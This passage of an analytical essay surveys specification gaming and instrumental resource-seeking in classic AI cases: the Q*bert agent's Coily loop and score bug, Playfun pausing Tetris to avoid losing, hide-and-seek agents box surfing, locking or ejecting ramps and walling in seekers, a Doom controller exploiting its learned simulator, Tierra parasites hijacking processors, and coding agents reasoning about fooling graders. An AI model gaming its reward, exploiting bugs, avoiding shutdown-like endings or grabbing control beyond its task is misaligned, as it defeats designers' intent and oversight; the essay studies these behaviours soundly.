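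The wiggle gave a robot nothing to store and no control over its opponents, but it did let the robot go where the game was supposed to stop it. The size of this advantage depends on how the walls are arranged. A robot can walk around a single wall in the open, so the wiggle mostly saves time there, but a robot inside a closed ring of walls could use it to reach the rest of the map. The twitching swimmer only reached the same water sooner, whereas a wall-walker can reach positions that should be inaccessible. Wall-walking is therefore a gain in options, but a small one in the setting that Lehman and colleagues describe, which makes it a borderline case like the search program that stayed in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge.

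The Sonic case is an even weaker example. In a 2018 OpenAI contest, agents played Sonic the Hedgehog and earned most of their reward by moving right. One agent learned to slip through the walls of a level. This put more of the level within reach, which again looks like a gain in options. But moving right through the wall also earned immediate reward, so it is hard to separate that reward from what the agent gained for later. Hide-and-seek agents that surf on boxes also get past walls, but by taking hold of an object.

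The strongest candidate for an example of gaining control comes from *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a neural network as the simulator. They chose a Doom scenario in which monsters throw fireballs and the player scores by staying alive. They trained the network on recordings of random play to predict what would happen next, then evolved a small controller entirely inside these predictions, without the real game. One of the controller's inputs was the network's internal memory, which gave it information that no ordinary player has.

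In some runs the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. This passes all three questions, because the controller could determine what the monsters did, its survival depended on this, and Ha and Schmidhuber had wanted it to learn to dodge. The controller gained control over its environment and, unlike with the twitch or the wiggle, affected something other than its own body.

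That control existed only inside the faulty predictions. In its training world, the controller survived for more than 2,000 time steps on average, close to the maximum. In the real game, it lasted about 200, roughly as long as a player that moves at random. *Specification Gaming Examples* records a related problem in which planning programs that rely on a learned model of their environment tend to choose plans that run through the parts the model gets most wrong. Such a planner's forecast doesn't come true, whereas the Doom controller trained entirely in a world where its trick worked.

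Ha and Schmidhuber made the monsters harder to manipulate by adding more randomness to the learned simulator's predictions. At the best setting they tried, the controller survived for about 900 steps in the simulator and nearly 1,100 in the real game.

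## Extra lives in Q*bert and a paused game of Tetris

A spare life in a video game is more clearly a resource than the energy of a twitching swimmer, because a player can keep it, count it and use it later. In two of the best-known cases of specification gaming, an agent playing Q*bert repeatedly died on purpose and got the life back, and a program playing Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost and never resumed.

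### An agent that died for points

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while enemies, including one called Coily, give chase. The Parker Brothers manual for the Atari 2600 version (1988) lists 25 points for each cube and 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s on Q*bert and seven other Atari games. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers plays each game, receiving four recent screen images and outputting a joystick movement. In each generation, the algorithm makes 798 variants of the network by adding random noise to its numbers, and each variant plays one episode. The algorithm then averages the 50 best variants, giving higher scorers more weight, and starts the next generation from that average.

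Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after the first death, through the remaining lives, for up to 25,000 steps, so that the algorithm could find strategies that span several lives. If they had ended each episode at the first death, evolution could not have rewarded the behavior one of the agents developed.

That agent collected some points at the start and then stopped working on the level. It waited until Coily was right next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died. The agent lost a life, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues say the kill brought enough points to earn an extra one, and the agent kept repeating the cycle. They give no separate score for it.

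The agent doesn't build up spare lives in this loop, because each round uses one life and earns one back, which is only enough to keep the loop going. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* mentions the extra life but not the one that the agent gives up, so it reads as if spare lives accumulated. Suppose the agent starts with one life in reserve. It loses that life when it jumps and regains it when it kills Coily. After 100 rounds, it has 50,000 more points, at the manual's value of 500 per Coily, but still one life in reserve. If each kill earned two lives, it would have 101 in reserve and could use them for risky play later in the game, which would be a clear gain in resources.

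It isn't certain that the points earn the extra life. According to the manual, players get bonus lives after the first five rounds and then after every four, not at a particular score. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened on the AtariAge forum, one player describes what sounds like the same trick and says that if Coily jumps onto the top cube just as Q*bert jumps off it, Coily also goes over the edge and the death doesn't count. On that account the agent never loses a life, though the number of lives stays the same under either explanation.

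The agent's cycle of losing and regaining lives does not count as a gain in resources, because the agent used up each life as soon as it had earned it. The agent arguably has a dependable way of replacing lives, which ordinary players lack, but if the forum's explanation is right, this covers only deaths that coincide with Coily's jump. The same player reports that Coily will sometimes leap to his death while Q*bert stays on the pyramid, although this takes several tries. If kills really do earn lives, the agent could have used this method to build up a reserve.

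In another game, Alien, the same algorithm learned to pick up an item that makes the player temporarily invincible, then wait where new enemies appear and collect points for eliminating them. The agent did not respond when the invincibility wore off. Invincibility is a resource, and the later points depended on it. But the game's makers put the item there for this purpose, so it is hard to call picking it up specification gaming, even if the agent neglected the rest of the level.

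### A level that did not end

In the second Q*bert exploit, which did not involve lives, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. Instead of advancing to the second round, the game made the cubes blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happened.

Three agents trained with the same settings each played 30 games that differed slightly at the start. Their average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. An OpenAI algorithm run for comparison reached 12,775 at best. The highest average is misleading because the agent that earned it, which had found the bug, scored low in 22 of its 30 games. It must have scored close to a million points in each of the other eight.

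One hobbyist on AtariAge reported reproducing the bug on a real console, but Atari Compendium, a reference site, notes that on a real cartridge the same moves bring out a red Coily who ends the round. The most detailed explanation comes from a 2020 reply in a thread started by LS650 (2018), though the person who replied had not tested it. According to the reply, the timer for the end-of-level bonus sits in memory directly after a list of the horizontal positions of objects on the pyramid. If a known fault in Coily's movement carries him one row below the pyramid, his position overwrites the timer, which then never reaches zero.

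Whatever the cause, the agent stayed in a level that should have ended, and its later points depended on that. Similarly, in the treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge, a search program blocked the move to the next level. Both are borderline, narrow gains in control. The Q*bert gain was also unreliable, since the trick failed in most of the test games.

### How Playfun worked out what winning means

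Both Q*bert agents were guided by the game's score. Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a system for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console, that has to infer the objective instead. He published the paper at a conference for joke papers, but the program is real.

The console has only 2,048 bytes of general working memory, and its games store important values at fixed locations in it. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the world and another the level. Murphy played the beginning of a game himself and recorded the memory 60 times a second. A first program then searched the recording for values that went up, on the assumption that winning always means increasing some value.

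Single bytes are not enough for this. After world 1, level 4, Mario moves to world 2, level 1, so the level number drops just as he makes progress. Murphy therefore compares lists of bytes in the way a dictionary orders words. With w for the world and l for the level,

(w₁, l₁) < (w₂, l₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and l₁ < l₂.

The program looks for lists of memory locations whose values, compared in the listed order, never went down during some stretch of the recording. It builds many lists from different stretches and weights each by how far it rose between the first frame and the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted lists together form the objective.

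This procedure can't distinguish a score from other values that go up steadily while a person plays, such as frame counters and the marker that tracks the position in the music. The objectives for Tetris seem to have included some frame counters.

The second program, Playfun, plays the game in an emulator, which imitates the console and can save and restore the game at any instant. Playfun keeps 40 "futures", sequences of button presses lasting about 1 to 13 seconds. It assembles them mostly from fragments of Murphy's play. It chooses the next sixth of a second of play in these steps.

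1. It takes the opening of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. It tries out each candidate in the emulator, followed by each of the 40 futures in turn, and checks how the objectives stand at the end.
3. It goes back to the present and plays the candidate with the most promising results.
4. It throws out the worst futures and replaces them with random ones or with altered copies of the best.

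That can mean 1,600 trial runs for a single move. Computing a thousand frames, or about 17 seconds of play, took roughly an hour on a fast desktop computer.

### Why it paused Tetris

Murphy tuned Playfun on Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on other games without changing the settings. It played Tetris very badly and never completed a line. It put pieces down as soon as it could, without fitting them together, possibly because placing a piece earns a few points. When the stack had nearly reached the top, Playfun paused the game right before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused.

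Murphy doesn't trace this decision step by step, but his account of the search suggests an explanation. Playfun could press the start button, which pauses the game, because Murphy had pressed it to get through the menus. With the stack at the top, every future in which play continued soon ended in a game over. A paused future could still show a little progress if a counter or the music marker kept moving. Murphy tentatively gives this explanation for similar pauses in another game, Bubble Bobble.

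Playfun scores each candidate by the futures in which the objectives rise, and the score cannot fall below zero. At this step, losing the game therefore counts as little or no gain rather than as a large loss. A few ticks of a counter would be enough to make pausing score higher.

In Bubble Bobble, where a small dinosaur called Bub traps monsters in bubbles, Playfun paused the game only temporarily. On Bub's last life, when none of its futures looked good, it paused for about a thousand frames while it discarded futures and generated new ones. Once it found a good one, it resumed play, and Bub quickly killed three monsters.

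This pause is less famous than the one in Tetris, but it is arguably a better example of an instrumental gain. While the monsters stood still, Playfun got about a hundred extra rounds of search, or around an hour of computing at its usual speed. Computing time is a resource, and the three kills depended on what the search found. It is debatable whether Murphy meant to allow this gain, since human players also pause to think. He considered the start button a nuisance but was reluctant to forbid it. There is also no sign that Playfun paused in order to search for longer. If Murphy's explanation is right, it paused because of the moving music marker, and the extra search was a by-product.

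### Lives as something to spend

Playfun readily gave up lives until it reached the last one. Bub reappears in a corner of the screen shortly after dying, so Playfun used death as a quick way to get there. After finally finishing the second level, Mario jumped straight into the first easy pit of the third. Murphy's explanation is that lives were not part of the objective and that going back one screen was no great loss. In both games, Playfun gave up a resource that a human player would have guarded, in return for a change of position.

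Agents in the game Road Runner make a similar trade. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that they learn to die at a precise moment in the first level, which makes them repeat part of it. The first level is easy and the second takes a long time to master, so an agent scores more by replaying the first. Saunders and colleagues attribute the behaviour to these extra points, while *Specification Gaming Examples* says the agent does it to avoid losing in level 2. This is the opposite of building up resources, because the agent ends up with fewer lives and no further into the game.

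An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge did gain an extra resource and a new option. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes training the agent by starting it near the end of a recorded game and moving the starting point back as it improved. The agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. In its best-known run, enough time passed for a key to reappear, and the extra key let the agent take a different route from the one in the recording.

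It is doubtful, though, that the agent gamed anything. OpenAI wrote on the page where it published the code that the agent exploits a flaw in the emulator, but in their later paper, Salimans and Chen call the reappearing key a feature of the game that they had not known about. It may also be intentional, according to the note in the catalog. If so, the agent used the rules better than its designers did, like AlphaGo with move 37. The key also may not have earned the extra points, which Salimans and Chen attribute to additional diamonds along the way.

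### Is pausing self-preservation?

The Tetris pause looks like small-scale self-preservation. Playfun's trial runs showed that the game was about to end, and it made the only move that prevented this. It had not been given a goal of staying in the game. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behavior, because a system can usually do more for almost any objective if it keeps going. Pausing also preserves the option to resume play, which losing would have removed.

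But survival is useful as a means only if something comes after it. Once Playfun paused the game, it placed no more pieces and earned no more points, so it never used the option it had kept. The pause did not create that option either, since Playfun had it a moment earlier. Pausing postponed the loss indefinitely, but it was not a gain by the test applied to the other cases.

Playfun could have kept playing after losing at Tetris. In one long run, Mario lost all his lives, and Playfun started a new game and got back to the same spot. A new game of Tetris would have begun with an empty board and many more ways to continue. Playfun could still have reached a new game from the pause by resuming, losing and starting again, but that may have been too far off for its search, which looks at most 13 seconds ahead.

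The word "self" is also a poor fit, because Playfun's objective refers only to bytes in the console's memory, and Playfun itself is not in that memory. Tetris has no character who could die. Bubble Bobble does, and in that game Playfun threw lives away until it had one left, then played cautiously. A general aversion to dying would have shown up earlier. Playfun more likely became cautious because losing the last life ends the game and sets back many of the numbers in the objective, while losing one of several lives changes little.

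A defender of the thesis could fairly reply that it never required a concept of self, only that being stopped gets in the way of the objective. That makes the Tetris pause a real, if very small, example of a system avoiding an ending because the ending would hurt its objective. The term "loss avoidance" describes this behaviour without suggesting a drive to survive. Playfun's disregard for spare lives shows how much the behaviour depends on which numbers the objective includes. In ice hockey, the same search found a more aggressive way to avoid defeat, which was to make an opposing player vanish.

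Playfun runs the losing futures in the emulator and compares them with the paused ones before it acts, so it literally foresaw the loss and avoided it. By contrast, the Q*bert agent's network turns four recent images into a movement without trying out what would follow. Evolution favoured it because networks that happened to jump when Coily was close finished their episodes with higher scores.

Selection can still reward consequences that fall well beyond a planner's time horizon. Playfun could look only 13 seconds ahead, while the score used to select Q*bert networks covered a whole episode, including all deaths and recovered lives. An agent can therefore evolve to give up a life now for points much later without representing either the loss or the gain.

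## Hide-and-seek agents that took control of boxes and ramps

Agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to prepare much further ahead than the Q*bert agent, which gave up a life for points that came moments later. They spent the start of each game moving and locking objects, which brought no immediate reward. Late in training, the hiding team tried to lock every movable object in the arena.

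Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe a hide-and-seek experiment they ran at OpenAI to see whether competition could teach agents to use objects without a separate reward for each skill. Whenever one side in a contest improves, the other faces a harder problem, so both sides keep getting new tasks to learn from.

### The rules of the game

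One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena whose walls and rooms change from game to game. The arena contains two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. An agent can move, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40 per cent, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns anything. In each of the remaining 144 steps, each hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. A hider can therefore earn at most 144 points, and each step in which any hider is seen lowers that total by 2. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10. The reward does not depend directly on boxes or ramps.

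The preparation phase makes an instrumental gain easier to recognise here than in most of the classic cases. A hider that locks a ramp during preparation gets zero reward for doing so, whereas the Sonic agent earned points as it slipped through a wall. Training can only have reinforced ramp-locking because of what happened later in the episode. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away still counted for about 83 per cent of its full value when the agents learned from early actions.

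### Six strategies

The same neural network controlled both teams, and it started out acting at random. Six strategies then appeared in order.

1. The hiders run away and the seekers chase them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in.
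4. Ten million episodes later, the hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build.
5. At about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers start "box surfing". They drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. The hiders lock all the boxes before they build. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this at 458 million episodes.

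The seekers' box surfing surprised Baker and colleagues. They had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps away, since that seemed to leave the seekers without a tool.

Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues interpret this as division of labour. The increase is modest for three times as many hiders, perhaps because larger teams sometimes ran out of boxes to lock. One or two hiders often could not lock everything before the seekers started moving, which probably explains why the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter surfing.

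The sequence also depended on the arena and the training setup. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one hider against one seeker, the hider ran away and used a box as a movable shield instead of building a shelter. When they used a quarter of the usual amount of experience in each training update, the agents never learned to defend against ramps.

### Why a seeker could ride a box

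A person standing on a box on a frictionless floor has to push the box backwards to move forwards. The box pushes the person forwards with equal force, so the two forces cancel and the pair's centre of mass doesn't move.

In the simulator, an agent's move action applies an external force F to its body, with no reaction force on anything else. This looks like walking when the agent is on the floor, but the action works just as well when the agent isn't touching the floor. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so if an agent grabs the box underneath it and moves, both accelerate at F/(m + M), where m + M is their combined mass. The designers had simplified walking, and the seekers exploited this to ride on boxes.

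According to Quanta Magazine, the seekers still needed a ramp because the boxes were too high to climb without one. The hiders had locked the ramps in place, but a seeker could still bring a box to a locked ramp and use the ramp to climb onto the box.

### What each behaviour gained

The three questions about gains have different answers for different behaviours in the experiment, though people often discuss it as one example. The table covers the six strategies, three exploits that Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists among OpenAI's surprising findings, and one behaviour from a variant of the game.

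| Behaviour | What the team gained | Did the designers mean to allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Nothing lasting | Yes | Ordinary play |
| Building shelters | Cover for the rest of the episode | Yes | Permitted gain |
| Carrying ramps to shelters | A way over the walls | Yes | Permitted gain |
| Locking ramps away | Control over where seekers can go | Yes | Permitted gain |
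| Box surfing | Movement and a view over walls | No | Borderline gain in options |
| Locking all the boxes | Control over the remaining movable objects | Yes | Permitted gain |
| Running off with a box | Distance from the seekers | No | Exploit without a clear new gain |
| Pushing ramps out of the arena | Control over where seekers can go | No | Yes to all three questions |
| Launching off a ramp | Height for a moment | No | Exploit without a clear new gain |
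| Walling in the seekers | Control over the opponents themselves | Disputable | Depends on the designers' purpose |

Locking ramps is the clearest example of the agents taking control of resources. A locked ramp stays where it is for the rest of the episode, and the seekers cannot release it. Hiders have little use for ramps, so they benefit only by keeping the seekers from using them. But locking a ramp is good play, like winning a rook in chess. The designers supplied the lock action, stopped each team from undoing the other's locks, and held the seekers still so that the hiders could rearrange the arena. According to Quanta Magazine, nothing the agents did up to and including ramp defence surprised the designers.

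A simpler version of the arena, in which agents could lock boxes but not ramps, gives some idea of how robust this behaviour is. There the hiders learned another way to keep the ramp from the seekers, by pulling it into their room and then blocking the doors with boxes.

The hiders came closest to taking everything when they locked all the boxes. A full set has nine boxes and two ramps, and a team that locks all eleven objects leaves the seekers nothing to move. The designers had not foreseen this, but it uses the same permitted action for the same purpose.

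Surfing, the famous exploit, mainly helps the seeker move around. It gives the seeker access to a shelter after the hiders have put the ramps out of the way. The box is not a new resource, since any seeker could already grab an unlocked one, and the seeker has no lasting hold on it. On a strict reading, the answer to all three questions is yes, as it was for the robots that climbed walls in NERO. But part of the benefit is immediate, because a seeker on top of a box can see over walls, and seekers are rewarded for seeing hiders. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent.

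Hiders also removed ramps from the arena, which is a stronger example but much less famous. Packt Hub reports that they did this by abusing the contact physics, and Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, adds that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. This gains more than locking a ramp does, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp to get onto a box but can't use one outside the walls. The designers probably didn't want this, since in the simpler arena they penalised agents for taking objects outside. So hiders used a bug to take a resource away from their opponents, and their later score depended on the seekers not having it. The evidence is thin, because neither account gives the number of games in which this happened or its effect on the score.

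The other two exploits gained the agents less. A seeker that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch itself upwards, but it lost that height when it landed, and seekers could already get over walls by climbing a ramp. Before the designers penalised leaving the play area, hiders would occasionally take a box and run away with it endlessly. They used a permitted object as a shield and ran into space that had always been open to them. The penalty of −10 for each step outside cancelled the reward from ten steps of successful hiding.

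### When the hiders trapped their opponents

Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which the seekers collect food. Three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes share an arena with 50 food pellets. The seekers gain 3 points for each pellet they collect, and the hiders lose 3. The seekers cannot move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and the hiders cannot move for the last 60, so any protection for the food has to keep working after the hiders stop moving.

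The hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The designers had hoped for a large fort around as much of the food as possible, and Baker and colleagues call the hiders' strategy completely surprising.

Trapping the seekers gave the hiders more control than locking any ramp, because it limited where their opponents could be. The hiders' later score depended on the trap. It is less clear whether it was specification gaming. The hiders did their task of protecting the food very well, so the trap could be a welcome surprise, like AlphaGo's move 37. But the designers had introduced this variant to encourage large forts, and the reward didn't produce them. They held the seekers still to give the hiders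 time to build, and probably never considered that the hiders might push the seekers around.

### Agents that only explored

Agents in a room full of loose objects might move them around regardless of what they are rewarded for. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained other agents with no game to win and rewarded them only for reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent received 0.1/√N for a situation it had met N times, so the reward fell from 0.1 the first time to 0.01 the hundredth.

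These agents moved boxes a great deal when a "situation" consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, but much less when it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything a hide-and-seek agent observes. In its article on the project, OpenAI describes their handling of objects as seemingly undirected, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. The shelters therefore came from the competition, not from a general tendency to play with boxes.

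This comparison is weaker evidence about instrumental convergence. The exploring agents had a different goal and built no shelters, but they were rewarded partly for putting boxes in new places, so doing that was not a means to a further goal. They also had no opponents, so they had little reason to lock ramps away.

### Carlsmith's inference

Carlsmith uses the experiment as an early example of AI systems "discovering" that acquiring resources is useful. The trainers rewarded only hiding and seeing, but the position of the boxes and ramps strongly affected the reward, so both teams had a reason to control them and learned to do so. Carlsmith expects the same dynamic in more complex settings, because money, computing power, infrastructure and social influence are useful for a very wide range of objectives, and a capable enough system that plans ahead should be expected to take this into account.

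Carlsmith also notes that the hiders wanted the ramps mainly because the seekers could use them. In a competition, an agent has reason to control anything that would help its opponents, even things it has no use for. He thinks this could matter if AI systems and humans ever become adversaries.

He adds substantial caveats: the world was a simple simulation, he doesn't know how much planning to ascribe to the agents, and the trainers were not trying to discourage resource-seeking. The set-up looked to him like a test of whether tool use would emerge, though he had not investigated its history. The published details support that impression. The team had predicted that the hiders would build forts, according to Quanta Magazine. Baker and colleagues also found that agents could need much more training when each had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, and their main version used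 shared locks.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further, saying that the agents learned to use tools as an instrumental goal, which made them more powerful. The tool use was instrumental, since nothing but the rewards could have reinforced it during preparation, but this doesn't show that the agents had a goal of possessing tools or any general idea of what tools are good for.

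One follow-up test suggests that the agents did not understand why boxes make good walls. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five other tasks with the same kinds of objects, including one in which an agent had to build a shelter around a cylinder. An agent that understood why boxes make good walls should have learned this task faster than one that started from scratch. But after hundreds of millions of games, the hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly and ended with the same score. They were more flexible within the game. When the arena contained three or four ramps instead of two, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, so they had not simply memorised what to do with a pair of ramps.

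Newer agents start with that general knowledge. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained model played a one-against-one version of the game. It saw the arena only through computer-generated images, acted by writing short programs, and kept written notes between rounds of five games. The hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, and the seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10, or within about 50 games. The 2019 agents needed about 100 million episodes to learn to use ramps. *AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a direct comparison of efficiency, because the new agents already knew about tools from their earlier training. The 2019 experiment is better evidence for Carlsmith's narrow point, because its agents started with no knowledge of ramps and came to control them because it improved their score.

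### Does power count when the game calls for it?

If the designers supplied the locks and wanted the agents to use them, locking may not tell us anything about power-seeking. A similar objection appears in *Instrumental convergence bounty*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that asked for examples of instrumental convergence. The poster was not satisfied with the strategy game Civilization IV, because taking over the world is the intended way to win it. The poster wanted cases with "a correct non-power-maximizing solution", such as a system that is supposed to duplicate a strawberry but takes over the world to improve its research on strawberries.

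A commenter replied that an example need not be surprising, since a theory should first pass ordinary tests, and any game with resources or a currency would provide such a test. World conquest is not the winning condition, at least in later versions of Civilization, so an agent that gathers gold or food is acquiring it as a means to winning. The poster accepted the objection that even a well-behaved strawberry-duplicator would need equipment and research, but thought that an aligned system should keep to a resource budget or decline the task.

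Hide-and-seek falls between their examples. A hider can play correctly by staying behind a wall, without controlling anything, but that is often not enough against seekers with ramps, and the game lets hiders lock objects to help. The locked ramps are a good example of instrumental convergence by the commenter's standard, but not by the poster's, because nobody minded the locking. When hiders pushed ramps out through the outside walls, they came closer to what the poster wanted, since they were allowed to lock the ramps instead.

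The instrumental convergence thesis supports the commenter because it is about what is useful, and controlling a ramp is just as useful when the designers approve. Counting only unwanted gains would also exclude every well-designed game from the start. The poster's best answer is that people worry about AI systems taking more than the task needs or the owners permit. If an agent may lock everything without penalty, its behaviour can't show whether it would stop at those limits.

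Penalizing locks would make the experiment more informative. Hiders score 2 more points per step when hidden than when seen, so a lock that keeps them out of sight for ten more steps is worth 20 points to each of them. Well-trained hiders would still use that lock if it subtracted 5 points from each of them, but not if it subtracted 25. They would stop locking once the penalty outweighed the gain, which need not be where the designers would want them to stop. The −10 penalty for leaving the play area worked in the same way, because it was large enough to outweigh what agents gained by leaving.

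### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argued in June 2026 that the case for an AI catastrophe needs agents that would pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity, which is much more than sometimes pursuing useful things. He points out that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, but hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce faulty goals and gives several examples. An agent that was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The chest agent is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a goal that worked well in training leads to the wrong behaviour in a new setting. Thorstad writes that no existing example of that kind comes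 close to the degree of failure that the catastrophic claim requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

Thorstad makes a separate argument about misspecified rewards, which include most of the classic cases. Drastic errors are easy to imagine if designers have to write a goal as a short formula, such as curing cancer as fast as possible. Future systems may not need goals in this form, because language models understand morality and human instructions well. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the cancer goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

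His paper does not discuss the hide-and-seek experiment or reply to Carlsmith's use of it, but its general argument applies to the experiment. The hiders controlled at most eleven objects, for at most 240 steps, mainly by permitted means. Their reward gave no value to the seekers' freedom of movement, so they had nothing to weigh against the benefit of locking. An agent that cared about several things might have shown restraint, but this experiment could not test that.

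Carlsmith's best reply is that he uses hide-and-seek only to illustrate how a system can come to control useful things that nobody rewarded it for controlling, with the amount depending on what is within reach and what earns reward. He can also question the evidence from GPT-4o. A model that can explain why a plan is wrong may still carry out a similar one if training rewards it. The coding agents in MIRI's survey, which reasoned in writing about how to fool the grader, evidently had some idea of what the grader was meant to check.

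Thorstad can answer that cheating on a test is still very far from disempowering humanity, and that the small arena makes the hiders seem more inclined to take control than they were. Here, "every movable object" meant a few boxes that a team could lock in under a hundred steps. Another variant of the game partly supports him. Food kept reappearing at random places within a central square, and hiders could earn extra reward by eating it while hidden. They learned to build a fort around the whole square when it covered 4 per cent of the arena, but when it covered about 6 per cent, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. This was probably a failure to learn a harder task rather than restraint, but the hiders' control still did not keep growing just because more of it would have been useful.

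## Digital organisms that took computing time and energy from one another

Digital organisms are small programs or simulated creatures that reproduce with occasional errors. Their runs aren't divided into episodes, unlike those of the hiders, which lost their boxes and ramps at the end of each one. An organism that obtains extra processor time or energy can use it to produce more offspring, which inherit whatever made the gain possible.

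Digital organisms provide the clearest classic examples of captured resources, but it is often hard to say what specification they gamed, because most evolve without a fitness function. Instead, they have to replicate themselves, as natural organisms do. The book chapter *Avida* describes passing on genetic information as what ultimately determines a natural organism's fitness.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer called Tierra, whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and he placed one copy in the empty memory. Every program in Tierra has its own simulated processor, and the real computer runs these processors in turn, each for a short time. Ray treats processor time as equivalent to energy and memory as equivalent to living space.

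Once programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them from the front of a queue. New programs join the back and programs that make errors move forward, so the reaper tends to remove old and faulty programs first. Random changes to the memory and copying mistakes supply the variation that evolution needs.

Programs in Tierra can read and run each other's code but cannot write over each other's memory. A complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened.

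### Parasites that ran a neighbour's code

A program in Tierra uses short patterns to mark where it begins, where it ends and where its copying routine starts. To use the routine, the program searches nearby memory in both directions for the right marker. Ray traced how one small error in a marker could create a parasite.

1. A mutation changes one bit in the marker for the copying routine, which makes it identical to the marker for the end of the program.
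2. When the program measures itself, it finds this false end and calculates a length of 45 instructions instead of 80.
3. It produces a daughter of 45 instructions, which lacks the copying routine.
4. The daughter searches for a copying routine and finds one in a neighbour, typically within 200 to 400 instructions.
5. The daughter's processor runs the neighbour's routine, which copies the daughter.

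The parasite uses its own processor, so it takes no computing time from its host. It borrows the host's information, and Ray notes that the host suffers only because it now has a stronger competitor.

How much the parasite gains by being short depends on how Tierra hands out time. Suppose a program of length L gets time slices proportional to Lᵏ, where the experimenter chooses k. The work of making a copy is roughly proportional to L, so the number of copies a program can make in a given period is proportional to

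Lᵏ / L = Lᵏ⁻¹.

If every program gets the same slice, k is 0, and a 45-instruction parasite can make about 1.8 (80/45) copies for each one its 80-instruction host makes. If slices grow in proportion to length, k is 1 and the advantage disappears. Ray found large numbers of parasites in communities where the time-sharing rule favoured small programs. In his longest runs, where k was 1, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions eventually replaced ones of around 80.

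Parasites also gave up an option, because they could copy themselves only near a host, while the original program could do so anywhere in memory. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, and the reaper removed them for these errors. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. The parasite needed less computing time to copy itself but depended on a host, so it would be odd to call it more powerful than its ancestor.

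### Hyper-parasites and cheaters

Running a neighbour's code is risky because that code can change what the processor running it does next. In Tierra, a processor keeps the location and length of the program it is copying in storage slots called registers. Ray found programs, which he called hyper-parasites, that overwrote these registers when a parasite used their copying routine.

An ordinary copying routine returns control to the parasite when it finishes, but the hyper-parasite's routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code. The hyper-parasite then measures itself again, which replaces the parasite's location and length in the registers with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. In a later description of Tierra, Ray (1996) explains that a hyper-parasite with a stolen processor can produce two daughters at once.

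A captured processor was a resource because the hyper-parasite could use it to make copy after copy of itself, until the reaper removed the parasite it came from. Unlike the parasites, hyper-parasites could also reproduce independently. But they drove the parasites to extinction, which left them no more processors to capture.

The hyper-parasites that remained were closely related, and some of their descendants evolved to cooperate. These programs were only 61 instructions long and could reproduce only in groups. After making a copy, a program's processor jumped to the end of the neighbour just before it in memory, then ran on into the beginning of its own program. This worked as long as the neighbour was similar.

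Cheaters 27 instructions long then evolved, which could sit between two cooperating programs. When a processor passed between the two programs, the cheater loaded its own location and length into the registers. It then sent the processor into the next program, past the point where that program would have measured itself. The next program's code therefore copied the cheater, using processor time that would otherwise have gone to the cooperators.

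### What there was to game

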